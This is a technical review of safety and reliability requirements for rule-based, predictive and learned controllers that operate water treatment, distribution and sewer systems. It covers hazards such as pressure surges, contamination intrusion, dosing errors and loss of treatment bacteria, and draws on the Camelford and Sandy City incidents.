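# Safety and reliability requirements for non-generative AI agents that control water infrastructure

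## Water systems, their controls, and what a non-generative agent is

A non-generative agent in a water system is software that reads measurements, works out a setting for a pump, valve, gate or chemical doser, and applies that setting, without producing text, code or other new content. Such agents range from the oldest, one-line rules that start a pump when a tank runs low, to the newest, neural networks that engineers train or evolve in simulation. Safety and reliability requirements are the limits, tests and fallbacks that a utility applies to such software before letting it act on a live system. They depend heavily on which equipment the software can control.

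### From the intake to the river

Raw water enters from a river, reservoir or borehole through intake gates and pumps. A typical treatment works then adds a coagulant to make fine particles clump, lets the clumps settle, filters the water and disinfects it, most often with chlorine. Software can set the intake flow and the coagulant and chlorine doses, and can schedule the backwashing that cleans each filter.

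Pumps lift the treated water into the distribution network of pipes, valves and storage tanks. A change in demand in one district shifts flows and pressures in others. Chlorine decays as it travels with the water, so the amount that reaches a tap depends on how long the trip took. Some networks add more chlorine at booster stations along the route. *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (Monsia, Young and colleagues, 2026) simulates a network with five such stations. The main controls are booster doses, pump speeds and valve positions, and the pumps and valves also regulate tank levels.

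Used water drains into sewers. In a combined sewer, rain shares the pipes with sewage, and a heavy storm can bring more water than the pipes hold. The surplus floods streets or spills untreated into a river. Engineers call this spill a combined sewer overflow. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) list gates, pumps and retention basins as the equipment that real-time control can adjust in *From Rule-based to Agentic*. The combined system they study, in an eastern Chinese city, has seven pumps at two stations. Control is mostly a matter of timing, because a basin that the pumps emptied before the storm can hold water that would otherwise spill.

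Bacteria do most of the treatment at a wastewater plant. *Benchmark Simulation Model No. 1* (BSM1), a simulated plant on which researchers compare controllers, has five reactor chambers and a settler. *Learning-based data-enabled economic predictive control with convex optimization for nonlinear systems* (2025) describes how bacteria in the first two chambers, which get no air, convert nitrate to nitrogen, while other bacteria in the three aerated chambers oxidise ammonium to nitrate. The usual controls are the air supply and the pumps that recirculate liquid and sludge. Describing even this simplified plant takes 145 differential equations.

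### Control layers

The basic unit of automation is the control loop. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes its parts in the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), where OT means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. A sensor takes a measurement, a controller compares it with a target value (the setpoint), and an actuator such as a valve or motor moves to bring the measurement closer to the setpoint. In water systems, the controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer near the equipment.

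A supervisory layer sits above the PLCs. Water distribution and sewer networks cover wide areas, so utilities run them through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), which gathers readings at a control centre and sends commands back out. In one of NIST's examples, the centre polls its field devices at intervals such as 5 or 60 seconds and sends new setpoints as needed. A treatment plant on a single site more often has a distributed control system, where the supervisory layer also issues setpoints for local controllers to carry out. Above this layer, an optimiser may plan pumping or aeration for the whole site hours ahead. Some processes also have a separate safety system, which forces the process into a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold.

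An agent usually sits in the supervisory or site-wide layer and writes setpoints. For example, it might set the dissolved oxygen target in an aerated chamber to 2 mg/L. The PLC then reads the oxygen probe every second or so and varies the blower speed to hold that level. If the agent crashes, the PLC keeps adjusting the blower to hold 2 mg/L, though that may be a poor target by evening. If the agent instead drives the blower directly, a crash can leave the blower at its last speed while the load on the plant changes. In that case the agent also takes over tasks that the PLC used to do, such as ramping the motor gently and not restarting it too soon.

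Writing setpoints is gentler on equipment, but it isn't a safety barrier, because a PLC will hold a bad setpoint as closely as a good one. Research prototypes often don't specify what lies between the controller and the equipment. The controllers in both Tian's and Monsia's simulations output pump states or chlorine injections, and a utility that installed either would have to decide which lower-level loop, if any, to put between that output and the machine.

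### What counts as a non-generative agent

The term "non-generative agent" comes from a distinction in *GenAI models for urban water systems* (Latifi, Beig Zali and Savić, 2025). Generative AI creates new content such as text, code or images, while agentic AI perceives, decides and acts autonomously towards defined goals. A generative agent does both, but a system can be agentic without being generative. The paper gives reinforcement learning, model predictive controllers and rule-based automation as examples of non-generative agents.

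This definition of "agent" is broad enough to cover a float switch, although few plant engineers would call a level-triggered pump an AI agent. Official usage is nearly as broad. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other government agencies, counts ladder logic (the relay-diagram style in which technicians program PLCs) as AI that does not use machine learning. The guidance concentrates on machine learning and language models, on the grounds that they raise more complex safety and security questions, but operators may also apply it to logic-based automation. The broad definition is more useful for deciding what could go wrong with a pump because it groups controllers by what they do to equipment.

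### How each kind chooses an action

A rule-based controller checks conditions and looks up the matching action. *Water network controls*, a software guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives the pattern as "IF condition; THEN action". In EPANET, the agency's simulator of pipe networks, such a rule takes one line and can open or close a pipe, or change a pump speed or valve setting, according to a tank level, a pressure or the time. In an example from EPyT-Flow, a toolkit for generating water-network data, pump 9 starts when the level in tank 2 falls below 110 and stops when it rises above 140. The gap keeps the pump from switching on and off repeatedly around a single threshold. Rules can also start pumps in stages. In a sewage example from tbn2net's *SWMM* help page, one pump starts when the depth passes 5, a second joins it above 7, and both stop at 3. None of these rules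 contains a forecast. Tian and colleagues found that the level-triggered pumps in their sewer model started only after the rain had begun.

Model predictive control (MPC) searches for an action instead of looking one up. Tian and colleagues built an MPC as a benchmark for a language-model controller. Every 10 minutes, it feeds the rainfall forecast and the current state of the sewers into a hydraulic model, simulates the next 30 minutes under many candidate pump schedules, and picks the schedule with the least flooding and overflow. It carries out only the first 10-minute step, then repeats the process with fresh measurements. Across ten simulated storms, it cut the spilled volume by 79 to 95 per cent compared with the level-triggered rules. Those results are close to the best achievable, because the researchers gave the MPC a perfect rain forecast, complete knowledge of every level and flow,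 and unlimited computing time. Each step took more than 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) to compute, which is too slow for a controller that must decide every 10 minutes.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the search for good actions happens during training, before the controller is put into use. The controller tries actions in a simulator and receives a reward based on their results, and the training algorithm shifts it towards actions that earned more. Monsia and colleagues trained a chlorine controller this way for 2.71 million steps with proximal policy optimisation, a standard RL method. One neural network (the actor) proposed injections while another (the critic) estimated future reward. After training, only the actor is used as the control policy. It converts sensor readings into doses without comparing alternatives or checking a forecast. How well the policy performs depends on the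 reward used to train it. In this case the reward was a sum of four scores, and the policy settled on injecting almost nothing at any station, which the researchers attributed to noise in that sum.

An evolved controller is also a fixed function when it runs, but it comes from selection. Monsia and colleagues bred populations of 350 small neural networks over 100 generations. Each network dosed a simulated water system. The algorithm favoured networks that no rival beat across all the objectives together, then crossed and mutated them, changing both their wiring and their weights. The full hydraulic simulator was too slow for so many trials, so the researchers used a second neural network to imitate it. They periodically ran the best controllers on the full simulator and retrained the second network on the results. This process produces a range of controllers with different trade-offs, and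 a person chooses one. Nobody writes down the chosen network's rule, and it is hard to work out from the weights.

### The common form

All four kinds of controller address the same problem. Let $x_t$ be the state of the plant at time $t$, $a_t$ the action and $d_t$ the disturbance, meaning whatever acts on the plant outside the controller's command. The plant then evolves as

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t, d_t).$$

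The objective is a running score that the controller is meant to optimize. The constraints are limits that $x_t$ and $a_t$ must satisfy regardless of the score. The controller is a policy $a_t = \pi(y_t)$, where $y_t$ is the information it receives, usually a small part of the true state plus, for an MPC, a forecast. In a rule-based controller, nobody may have written the objective down; it is implicit in the thresholds an engineer chose.

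| | Sewer MPC (Tian and colleagues) | Chlorine controllers (Monsia and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| State | Water level at every node, flow in every pipe | Chlorine and flow throughout the network; sensors cover 17 chlorine points and two pipes |
| Action | Settings for seven pumps | Chlorine injected at five stations, every five minutes |
| Disturbance | Rainfall | Demand, organic matter, contamination events |
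| Objective | Least flooding and overflow | Few breaches of the chlorine limits, even concentrations, low cost, smooth dosing |
| Constraint | What the modelled pumps and pipes can carry | Injection between 0 and 10,000 mg/L |

A limit affects the controller very differently depending on which of the last two rows it is in. Monsia and colleagues wanted chlorine in the network to stay between 0.2 and 0.4 mg/L, but they put that band in the objective, so a breach lowers the controller's score and the controller can make up the loss elsewhere. The only hard limit is on the injection, and it is so wide that it rules out very little. The researchers left infection risk, arguably the reason for chlorinating at all, out of the training objective because it depends on random contamination events, and measured it afterwards.

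Wastewater plants face the same kind of trade-off. *Learning-based data-enabled economic predictive control with convex optimization for nonlinear systems* scores performance on BSM1 by an effluent-quality index plus 0.3 times an operating-cost index, with lower scores being better. Under that formula, saving four cost units outweighs making the effluent one unit dirtier. If a discharge permit forbids the dirtier effluent, the permit limit has to be a constraint. Guaranteeing that a controller will satisfy a constraint is harder than stating one. *How Effective is Model Predictive Control in Real-Time Water Quality Regulation?* (2020) applied MPC to chlorine dosing in drinking-water networks. It called bounds on the state and the input critical in practice, but left a formulation that guarantees them to future work.

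### Degrees of authority

The same software can have very different amounts of control over a plant. An advice-only tool cannot send commands to the equipment. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) presents a simulator of this kind. An operator planning the next shift compares two aeration schedules, the simulator estimates how ammonium, nitrate, nitrous oxide and oxygen would change over 12 to 36 hours, and the operator decides. An agent that needs approval prepares a command, and a person releases it. An agent that doesn't need approval sends the command straight to the PLC or the machine, and people learn of it only if they are watching their screens.

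Operator approval is a weaker check when decisions are frequent. A chlorine controller that acts every five minutes produces 288 sets of doses a day, and an operator who has to confirm each one will probably stop reading them. NIST accepts that automatic control is necessary where people may be unable to meet timing requirements, but holds that human oversight is essential in most safety-critical operations. CISA advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before anyone notices. The requirements in the following sections are mainly for agents that act without approval, because no one checks their commands before they take effect.

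### Safety, reliability and security

Safety means that the system does no harm. NIST's definition covers death, injury, illness, and damage to equipment, property and the environment, so a burst main and a sewage spill into a river are both safety failures. Reliability means performing as required over time, despite sensor faults, storms and the ageing of the plant. Security means keeping unauthorised people from reading or altering data and commands, or from blocking access to them.

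A system can be reliable, safe or secure without being the other two. A dosing controller that holds its setpoint precisely for a year is reliable, but it is unsafe if the setpoint is too low to kill pathogens. A controller that shuts down at every odd reading may never overdose anyone but still leave a town short of water, and its unreliability then becomes a safety problem. An intruder with a stolen password can write a dangerous setpoint into a controller that works correctly, and the controller will then maintain it. Security measures can also interfere with safety, as when a login screen delays an operator who needs to stop a pump. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable.

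## How a wrong control action causes harm

A wrong command harms people through its effect on moving water, a chemical or a tank of bacteria, and the speed of that effect determines whether a person has time to step in. A valve that shuts too fast can burst a pipe within seconds, while a pump that removes too much sludge may not push a wastewater plant over its permit limits for a week or more.

### Pressure surge

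When a valve shuts or a pump stops, the water nearest to it changes speed first, and a pressure wave travels away along the pipe. Engineers call this surge, or water hammer. The Joukowsky equation gives the height of the wave:

$$\Delta p = \rho\, a\, \Delta v$$

Here $\rho$ is the density of water, $a$ is the speed of the wave and $\Delta v$ is the change in the water's speed. With a density of 1,000 kg/m³ and a wave speed of 1,000 m/s, stopping a flow of 1 m/s raises the pressure by a million pascals, or about 10 bar, which is more than most mains carry in normal service. *The Potential for Health Risks from Intrusion of Contaminants* (LeChevallier, Gullick and Karim, 2015) gives a rule of thumb of 50 to 60 psi for every foot per second stopped suddenly, or 11 to 14 bar per m/s.

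In the equation that LeChevallier and colleagues use, the wave speed is at most 4,660 feet per second (1,420 m/s) and falls as the pipe gets wider, thinner-walled or stretchier. The same valve movement therefore produces a smaller surge in a plastic main than in an iron one, so a closing speed that is harmless on one main may be harmful on another.

The equation describes the worst case, in which the valve finishes closing before the wave has travelled to the far end of the pipe and back. For a 5 km main at 1,000 m/s, that round trip takes 10 seconds. Slower closure usually means a lower peak, so the valve's closing speed matters as well as its final position. *Optimal Boundary Control for Water Hammer Suppression in Fluid Transmission Pipelines* (2014) optimises the closing schedule. An agent that outputs only "closed" leaves that schedule to the lower-level system that carries out the command.

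Surges can also happen every day without anyone noticing. EPA's *Protecting Water Quality Through Distribution System Pressure Management* (2021) describes a utility in the south-western US, serving 1.3 million people, that installed pressure monitors after three breaks on one PVC main. The monitors showed about 15 pressure swings a day, from below zero to 323 psi (22 bar), caused by the utility's own valve operations. Changing the valve procedures cut the peak to 160 psi. An agent that adjusts valves every few minutes could cause similar surges unless something limits how fast and how often it moves them.

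### Low pressure and contaminated water

The pressure wave also lowers the pressure downstream of a closing valve and in the main beyond a pump that has just stopped. Most networks leak, and water normally flows out through the leaks. If the pressure inside a pipe falls below that of the surrounding groundwater, groundwater flows in. This can happen while the pressure in the pipe is still positive, because groundwater standing 10 feet above a pipe presses on it with about 4 psi (0.3 bar).

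LeChevallier and colleagues describe a routine meter test in 2001 in which a treatment plant shut down its main pumps. Close to the plant, the pressure fell from at least 125 psi to as low as 18 psi. Several miles away, on high ground, it fell to minus 10 psi and stayed negative for 16 seconds. Operators repeated the test with the pump valves closing over 30 seconds instead of 20, and the pressure still went negative. An agent that monitored only the pressure at the pumps would have missed the negative pressure. An agent that took readings everywhere but only once a minute could also miss it, because a 16-second dip can fall between two readings.

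The amount of water that gets in depends mostly on the size of the hole. In the modelling that LeChevallier and colleagues cite, 30 seconds of negative pressure after a power failure, with groundwater 10 feet above the pipe, draws 1.2 gallons (4.5 litres) through an eighth-of-an-inch hole and 58 gallons (220 litres) through a one-inch hole. That water may contain viruses. Researchers took 66 samples of soil and water from right beside drinking-water pipes in six US states and found viruses in 56 per cent of them. Most were the vaccine strain of polio, but they also found hepatitis A and Norwalk virus.

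How often this makes people ill is much less certain. In one clear case in Finland, a drinking-water pipe and a sewer had broken at the same spot. According to *Two Drinking Water Outbreaks Caused by Wastewater Intrusion Including Sapovirus in Finland*, low pressure during a search for the leak in January 2018 most probably pulled wastewater into the network. The contamination affected about 4,000 people, and 463 went to local clinics with stomach illness. The water had no chlorine to kill incoming pathogens, and the utility took eight days to find the broken pipes.

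The evidence is thinner for ordinary network faults. Ercumen, Gruber and Colford (2014), in *Water Distribution System Deficiencies and Gastrointestinal Illness*, pooled studies from places with malfunctioning networks and found 34 per cent more stomach illness among people who drank tap water than among people who treated it again at the tap. The confidence interval runs from no difference to 79 per cent more. The association was significant in studies where people knew which water they were drinking, which may well have influenced what they reported. The National Academies' *Medium Priority Issues* ranks intrusion as a medium-priority problem for distribution systems, which seems about right.

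LeChevallier and colleagues monitored about ten water systems and rarely found negative pressures. Every case they knew of followed a power cut or some other pump shutdown. An agent whose objective rewards saving electricity will stop pumps several times a day.

### Empty and overflowing tanks

Tanks obey simple bookkeeping. The volume changes at the rate of inflow minus outflow:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = Q_{in} - Q_{out}$$

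Figures from the Lowermoor works in Cornwall, which had a serious accident in 1988, give a realistic sense of how quickly a reservoir can empty or overflow. Its treated-water reservoir held about 2,300 m³, and the works processed 255 m³ an hour. If the inflow stopped and customers kept drawing water at that rate, a full reservoir would last about nine hours. If the reservoir were 80 per cent full and customers stopped drawing water while the inflow continued, it would overflow in a little under two hours.

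When a tank empties, the district it supplies loses pressure. Firefighters lose their supply, air gets into the mains and pumps, and groundwater can enter through any leaking pipe. An overflow may waste only treated water, but in 2005 pumps at Taum Sauk in Missouri overfilled a hydropower reservoir until its wall gave way, and in 2025 water flooded equipment at the treatment plant in Richmond, Virginia, after a power failure.

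The agent's mistake usually comes well before the tank reaches a limit, but the operator may not have all of that time to correct it. For example, a controller might decide at 10 pm, when the tank is nine hours from its limit, to wait for cheap electricity at 3 am. If the pump then fails to start, the operator has four hours left to respond.

### Sewer overflow and flooding

The same water balance applies to sewers, except that nobody can turn off the inflow. Suppose a storm drops 20 mm of rain on 100 hectares of city and half of it, 10,000 m³, reaches the sewers. If the pipes downstream are already full and the city has an empty 6,000 m³ basin, 4,000 m³ overflows. If the controller left the basin half full by failing to drain it in dry weather before the storm, 7,000 m³ overflows.

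During a storm, an agent can only choose where the surplus water ends up. Closing a gate to protect a river can back sewage up into cellars. Pumping out a basin at the wrong moment moves the flood to a lower district. If the objective adds up the spilled volume, as in Tian's sewer controller, a spill into a cellar counts the same as a spill into a river unless someone gives the two different weights. Harm follows the command within minutes to a few hours, and a storm tends to affect every pumping station at once, when operators have the least attention to spare.

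### Too much or too little chemical

Chlorine decays in the pipes by reacting with organic matter in the water and with the pipe walls. The usual approximation is exponential:

$$C = C_0\, e^{-kt}$$

Water that leaves the works with 1.0 mg/L of chlorine, at a decay rate of 0.5 per day, has 0.37 mg/L left after two days. If warmer weather doubles the decay rate, only 0.14 mg/L remains. The same dose that protected the far end of the network in March can therefore leave it with almost no chlorine in August.

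The delay also makes correction difficult. When an agent detects low chlorine at a tap two days' travel from the treatment works and raises the dose at the works, the effect takes two days to reach the tap. At one decision every five minutes, the agent makes 576 decisions in that time. If it raises the dose slightly each time, an overdose is already in the pipes by the time the sensor shows any improvement. Cognizant's *Smarter Chlorination* (2026), the company's own account of Monsia's work, describes the same difficulty, in which the concentration at any point depends on decisions the controller made earlier and elsewhere.

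At the works, what counts is how long the chlorine has to act. Engineers multiply the concentration $C$, in mg/L, by the contact time $T$, in minutes, and call the product CT. EPA publishes tables of the CT that free chlorine needs for each organism. In water at 10 °C, killing 99.99 per cent of viruses takes a CT of about 6. Killing 99.9 per cent of *Giardia*, a parasite with a tough shell, takes about 112 at pH 7 and roughly 160 at pH 8. (Filters are supposed to catch most of the *Giardia* first.)

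Lowermoor's contact tank held about 415 m³, so at 255 m³ an hour the water spent an average of 98 minutes in it. The design called for at least 30 minutes. At 1.0 mg/L, 30 minutes gives a CT (chlorine concentration multiplied by contact time) of 30 mg·min/L, which is ample for viruses but far too low for *Giardia*. An agent can weaken disinfection without changing the chlorine dose, so a limit on the dose would not prevent it. Doubling the flow to refill a reservoir halves the contact time, as does letting the contact tank run half empty. Raising the pH to protect pipes from corrosion makes each milligram of chlorine less effective.

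Too little disinfectant can cause severe harm. In 2008 *Salmonella* got into the water supply of Alamosa, a Colorado town of about 8,800 people. *Economic and Health Impacts Associated with a Salmonella Typhimurium Drinking Water Outbreak* lists 434 reported cases, 20 hospitalizations and one death. Alamosa did not chlorinate its water, so no controller had failed, but a chlorine doser stuck at zero would leave another town equally exposed. Too much chlorine mostly causes slower harm, through by-products that researchers have linked to cancer.

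Other chemicals can hurt people within hours. Too little coagulant lets fine particles through the filters, along with *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that chlorine barely affects. Too much aluminium sulphate, a common coagulant, makes the water acidic enough to dissolve metal from household pipes.

### Losing the bacteria in a wastewater plant

The bacteria that turn ammonium into nitrate grow slowly, and a plant loses some of them whenever it pumps out surplus sludge. If $X$ is the mass of these bacteria, then

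$$\frac{dX}{dt} = \left(\mu - b - \frac{1}{\theta}\right) X$$

where $\mu$ is their growth rate, $b$ is their death rate and $\theta$ is the sludge age, the average time that sludge stays in the plant. BSM1, the simulated benchmark plant, uses a maximum growth rate of 0.5 per day and a death rate of 0.05. Even at maximum growth, a sludge age below about 2.2 days washes the population out. At half that growth, which is nearer to ordinary conditions when air or ammonium is short, the threshold is 5 days.

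An agent rewarded for saving electricity might shorten the sludge age from 10 days to 3, because fewer bacteria need less air. If growth stays at half its maximum, the bacterial population halves about every five days and is down to 15 per cent after two weeks. The energy bill is lower for most of that time. When the operator notices the ammonium rising and restores the old setting, the bacteria need between 5 and 19 days to grow back, depending on how close to their maximum rate they grow. Meanwhile, ammonium flows into the river, and ammonia is toxic to fish. Cutting the air supply or letting a storm flush sludge out of the settler does similar damage, sometimes much faster.

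### Limits on pressure, chlorine, turbidity and pH

Official limits are meant to prevent some of this harm. They vary by place, and some are not legally binding. In the table, turbidity is the cloudiness of water, measured in nephelometric turbidity units (NTU).

| Quantity | Limit | Jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure in normal operation | 35 to 100 psi (2.4 to 6.9 bar) at ground level | Wisconsin, operating rule |
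| Pressure during firefighting | At least 20 psi (1.4 bar) at ground level | Illinois, design rule |
| Chlorine entering the network | Not below 0.2 mg/L for more than four hours | US federal, surface-water supplies |
| Chlorine in the network | At most 4.0 mg/L, as a running annual average | US federal |
| Turbidity after filtration | At most 0.3 NTU in 95 per cent of monthly readings, never above 1 NTU | US federal, conventional and direct filtration |
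| pH | 6.5 to 8.5, advisory | US federal |
| pH | 6.5 to 9.5 | England |

The pressure rules come from the Wisconsin Administrative Code's *Distribution system normal pressure* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Distribution System Pressure*. According to the EPA, most US states use the same 20 psi minimum, and those with a maximum usually set it between 60 and 150 psi.

An agent needs limits on each action that are tighter than these legal limits, which regulators wrote to judge a utility's record over months. The chlorine maximum is an annual average, and one day at 100 mg/L followed by 364 days at 1 mg/L averages less than 1.3 mg/L. The four-hour allowance on low chlorine would let an agent that acts every five minutes make 48 consecutive bad decisions. A separate problem is that Wisconsin's pressure limit applies at every location in the network, and the agent has readings from only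 a few.

### Camelford, 1988

Two dosing accidents, neither involving AI, show how these routes work in practice. On 6 July 1988, a relief tanker driver delivered 20 tonnes of aluminium sulphate solution to the unmanned Lowermoor works, near the Cornish town of Camelford. He discharged it into the chlorine contact tank instead of the storage tank. The contact tank was the last stage before the treated-water reservoir, so the chemical bypassed the settling and filtering that would normally have removed most of the aluminium. If it had spread evenly through the tank, each litre would have contained nearly 50 grams of the solution. The official account of the accident is the *Subgroup Report on the Lowermoor Water Pollution Incident* (2013) by the Committee on Toxicity, a UK government advisory committee.

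The discharge began at 5.03 pm, and by about 8 pm customers were complaining of a foul taste. The works had a pH monitor that could alert control rooms in Exeter and Bodmin, but it was where water entered the contact tank. Staff blamed the acidity on the lime-dosing plant. At about 11 pm they began flushing the mains, which drew more of the aluminium sulphate into the network and killed fish in two rivers. The real cause emerged on the morning of 8 July, when someone noticed that the storage tank was low.

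The accident polluted the water supply of an estimated 20,000 people, according to the committee's covering paper, the *Report of the COT Subgroup on the Lowermoor Water Pollution Incident* (2012). One private sample from the morning of 7 July contained 28 mg/L of aluminium. The acid water also dissolved copper, lead and zinc from plumbing. The committee thought the copper had probably contributed to the stomach complaints. It judged delayed or lasting harm from the aluminium unlikely, but called the data sparse and recommended following up people who had been infants or in the womb at the time. However, BBC News' *Camelford water poisoning* reports that a coroner had said the incident may have contributed to one woman's death.

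Two safeguards were missing. Nothing physical stopped the driver from filling the wrong tank, and there was no automatic shut-off at the outlet. Contaminated water kept flowing to customers because stopping it depended on people working out what had happened, and they had the wrong explanation for a day and a half.

### Sandy City, 2019

The accident in Sandy City, Utah, is closer to what an agent might do. In December 2018 technicians replaced the PLC at a well that had been idle for more than a year, and someone left the fluoride dosing pump in manual ("hand") mode, which is for calibration and lets the pump run when no water is flowing. The pump started at about 6 pm on 5 February 2019. *Investigation Report* (Cooper and Wikstrom, 2019), which the city commissioned, found that the SCADA system had no alarm for this. Snow kept staff from making the next day's routine check.

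The first complaint came nearly 23 hours after the dosing pump started. A utility employee suggested that the caller's water softener might be the cause, but the caller didn't have one. On 7 February an operator checked SCADA and correctly confirmed that the well was off, but the screen wouldn't have shown the dosing pump. The pump had run for almost 44 hours when a compliance officer who happened to be nearby opened the well-house door, heard it and unplugged it.

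By then about 14 gallons of concentrated fluoride acid had gone into the system. Some samples contained about 40 times the federal fluoride limit of 4 mg/L, according to KSL's *Investigation*. KSL's *Report shows 239 people sickened in Utah fluoride overfeed; investigation continuing* gives the state drinking-water director's figure of 239 potential human exposures, though agencies' records may have counted some people twice.

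State and county regulators required a second inquiry into why the pump started. Officials had first blamed a power cut. According to The Salt Lake Tribune's *New report investigates causes, response to Sandy over-fluoridation incident last year* (2020), a flow-switch alarm had been keeping the pump off. Someone cleared an unrelated communication alarm, which also cleared the flow-switch alarm, and the pump started. The Tribune describes the switch as faulty. KSL's account of the same report says there was no indication of a fault, but that the switch was stuck open and someone had removed the alarm's visual alert.

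Either way, the missing safeguard was an interlock that worked in every mode. Cooper and Wikstrom treated the technical cause as outside their remit, but noted in a footnote that it should be possible to wire the fluoride pump so that it runs only when the well pump is running, except during a short calibration. Sandy had a weaker block, which one click on a different alarm released. An agent with permission to clear alarms could release it the same way, and would then read from SCADA that the well was off and everything was fine.

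### How long a person has to step in

A person can prevent harm only if

$$t_{detect} + t_{diagnose} + t_{act} < t_{harm}$$

In a pressure surge, an operator has only a few seconds to intervene, which is too short for anyone to react, so watching the screen after the command is sent is useless. Requiring approval before the command might help if the operator understood the hydraulics, but limits on valve and pump speed have to be in place beforehand. With tanks and sewers, an operator has minutes to hours, which is enough if an alarm reaches someone who is awake and has the authority to override the agent.

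Camelford and Sandy suggest that a water quality error can harm customers before operators can correct it. Water may take days to reach the far end of a network, but contaminated water reached the first Camelford customers within three hours. In both places, customers noticed the problem first, after the harm had started. Finding the cause then took about another 21 hours at Sandy and a day and a half at Camelford. An operator supervising an agent has one more possible cause to rule out, and will have to work out whether the agent, a sensor or the plant is at fault before acting.

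When a wrong control action damages the sludge, the operator has days or weeks to respond, but the damage is hard to notice because each day's reading is only slightly worse than the last. By the time ammonium crosses an alarm threshold, most of the bacteria are gone, and no command can bring them back quickly.

The hazards that a requirement has to address are these:

| Hazard | Typical wrong action | Time to harm | What needs a limit |
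|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure surge | Moving a valve or stopping a pump too fast | Seconds | Speed and frequency of every movement |
| Contaminated water entering pipes | Stopping pumps; draining a tank | Seconds to hours | Lowest pressure anywhere in the zone |
| Empty or overflowing tank | Pumping too late or too long | Hours | High and low level, with time left to recover |
| Sewer flooding or spill | Leaving a basin full; mistiming a gate or pump | Minutes to hours | Storage kept free; where surplus water may go |
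| Chemical overdose | Dosing too much, or with no flow | Hours | Total quantity dosed; dosing only with proven flow |
| Failed disinfection | Low dose, high flow or high pH | Minutes at the works, days at the far end | CT, and chlorine at the far end |
| Loss of treatment bacteria | Removing too much sludge; too little air | Days to weeks | Sludge age and oxygen |

An action that prevents one hazard in the table can cause another. Stopping every pump prevents an overflow, but it is also the surest known way to produce negative pressure. Shutting off a chlorine doser prevents an overdose, but disinfection will fail if the water keeps flowing.

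## How rule-based, optimising and learning controllers fail

A controller can issue any of these wrong commands even when it runs exactly as designed and every sensor and pump works. Its likely faults depend on how it chooses actions, so a fault typical of a neural network may be impossible in a list of rules, and vice versa.

### Rules and the cases nobody wrote for

A rule covers only the conditions its author thought of. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as "tank 2 is low" or "pump 4 is out for repair", have 1,024 possible combinations, and an engineer might write thirty rules. Most of the combinations the engineer didn't consider are harmless or never occur, but a few matter. Suppose one rule starts a pump when a tank runs low, and another stops the same pump when the pressure at its inlet drops. A burst main can trigger both at once. The pump then follows whichever rule the PLC executes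 last, which may depend on the order in which the rules were entered.

A controller that follows a fixed rule can also hold its target while the treated water exceeds its limits. *Benchmark Simulation Model no. 1 (BSM1)* (Alex, Benedetti and colleagues, 2008) defines a simulated plant with two simple default controllers. One holds the oxygen in the last chamber at 2 mg/L and the other holds the nitrate in the second chamber at 1 mg/L. In a simulated week of dry weather, the oxygen stayed within 0.4 mg/L of its target, but ammonium in the treated water was above its 4 mg/L limit for 17 per cent of the week and total nitrogen was above its own limit for 18 per cent. Compliance in BSM1 is based on the weekly average, but users must also report these periods above the limits. The oxygen target stayed the same even at the morning peak, because no rule raised it when more ammonium arrived.

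*Optimizing Control of Wastewater Treatment Plant With Reinforcement Learning* likewise attributes breaches of discharge limits to conventional controllers that can't adapt to a changing inflow. The paper proposes a learned replacement, which creates an incentive to criticise the old method. One large advantage of rules is that an engineer can read them and find the gap.

### Predictive control with a wrong model, no plan or no time

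An MPC looks for the cheapest plan that respects its limits. Safety margin usually costs money, so the cheapest plan tends to sit right on a limit, where a small error in the model is enough to cross it. Suppose the controller must keep at least 0.2 mg/L of chlorine at a tap two days away, and its model has chlorine decaying at 0.5 per day. The cheapest dose is

$$0.2 \times e^{0.5 \times 2} \approx 0.54 \text{ mg/L}$$

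If warm weather has doubled the real decay rate, only 0.07 mg/L reaches the tap, and any correction takes another two days to arrive.

Engineers who lack a physical model sometimes train a model on plant records instead. Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, did this with a week of readings from a pilot filtration unit at a water treatment plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta. They started each model from a real plant state and let it run forward, using each prediction as input for the next. Two of the models were neural networks trained to predict one step ahead. Their predictions tended to collapse after 50 to 100 steps, which is roughly one to two minutes because the plant logs its sensors once a second. Models that looked up the most similar moments in the records did much better, producing realistic membrane pressures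 for 30,000 steps. None of these models was used for control, but a model predictive controller (MPC) that planned half an hour ahead with one of the neural networks would be comparing its options using meaningless predictions.

Sometimes no plan satisfies the limits. Suppose a tank holds 300 m³ above its minimum level, and a burst main draws 200 m³ an hour more than the pumps can supply. The tank will fall below the minimum in an hour and a half whatever the pumps do, so a controller planning two hours ahead finds no feasible plan and the solver returns an error. Unless somebody decided beforehand what happens next, the pumps may simply keep their last command. The usual remedy is to soften the limit:

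$$\min \; J + \rho s \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x) \le s, \; s \ge 0$$

Here $J$ is the ordinary objective, $g(x) \le 0$ was the original limit, $s$ is the amount by which the plan may exceed it, and $\rho$ sets the penalty for exceeding it. The solver now always has an answer, but that answer may exceed the original limit.

The third weakness is computing time. Tian's sewer MPC took about 17 minutes to compute a decision that was due every 10 minutes. A utility could stop the search early and use the best plan so far, but that plan may not meet the limits. If it waits for the full answer, the sewers will have filled further by the time the plan is applied. Storms make both problems worse because conditions change quickly while the limits are tight.

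### Learned policies outside their training data

A neural network produces an output for any input, whether or not its training contained anything similar. BSM1 supplies separate inflow records for dry weather, a long rain and a week with two storms. A policy trained only on the dry record would still return an oxygen setpoint during a storm, but that setpoint would be an extrapolation from dry days. An MPC that can't find a plan can report an error, and a rule that doesn't apply does nothing, but the policy's output looks the same in familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

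Training on more varied conditions reduces the problem, but the records contain few examples of rare events. A simulator that covers a wide range of conditions helps only as far as it resembles the plant, and the differences between the two need separate tests.

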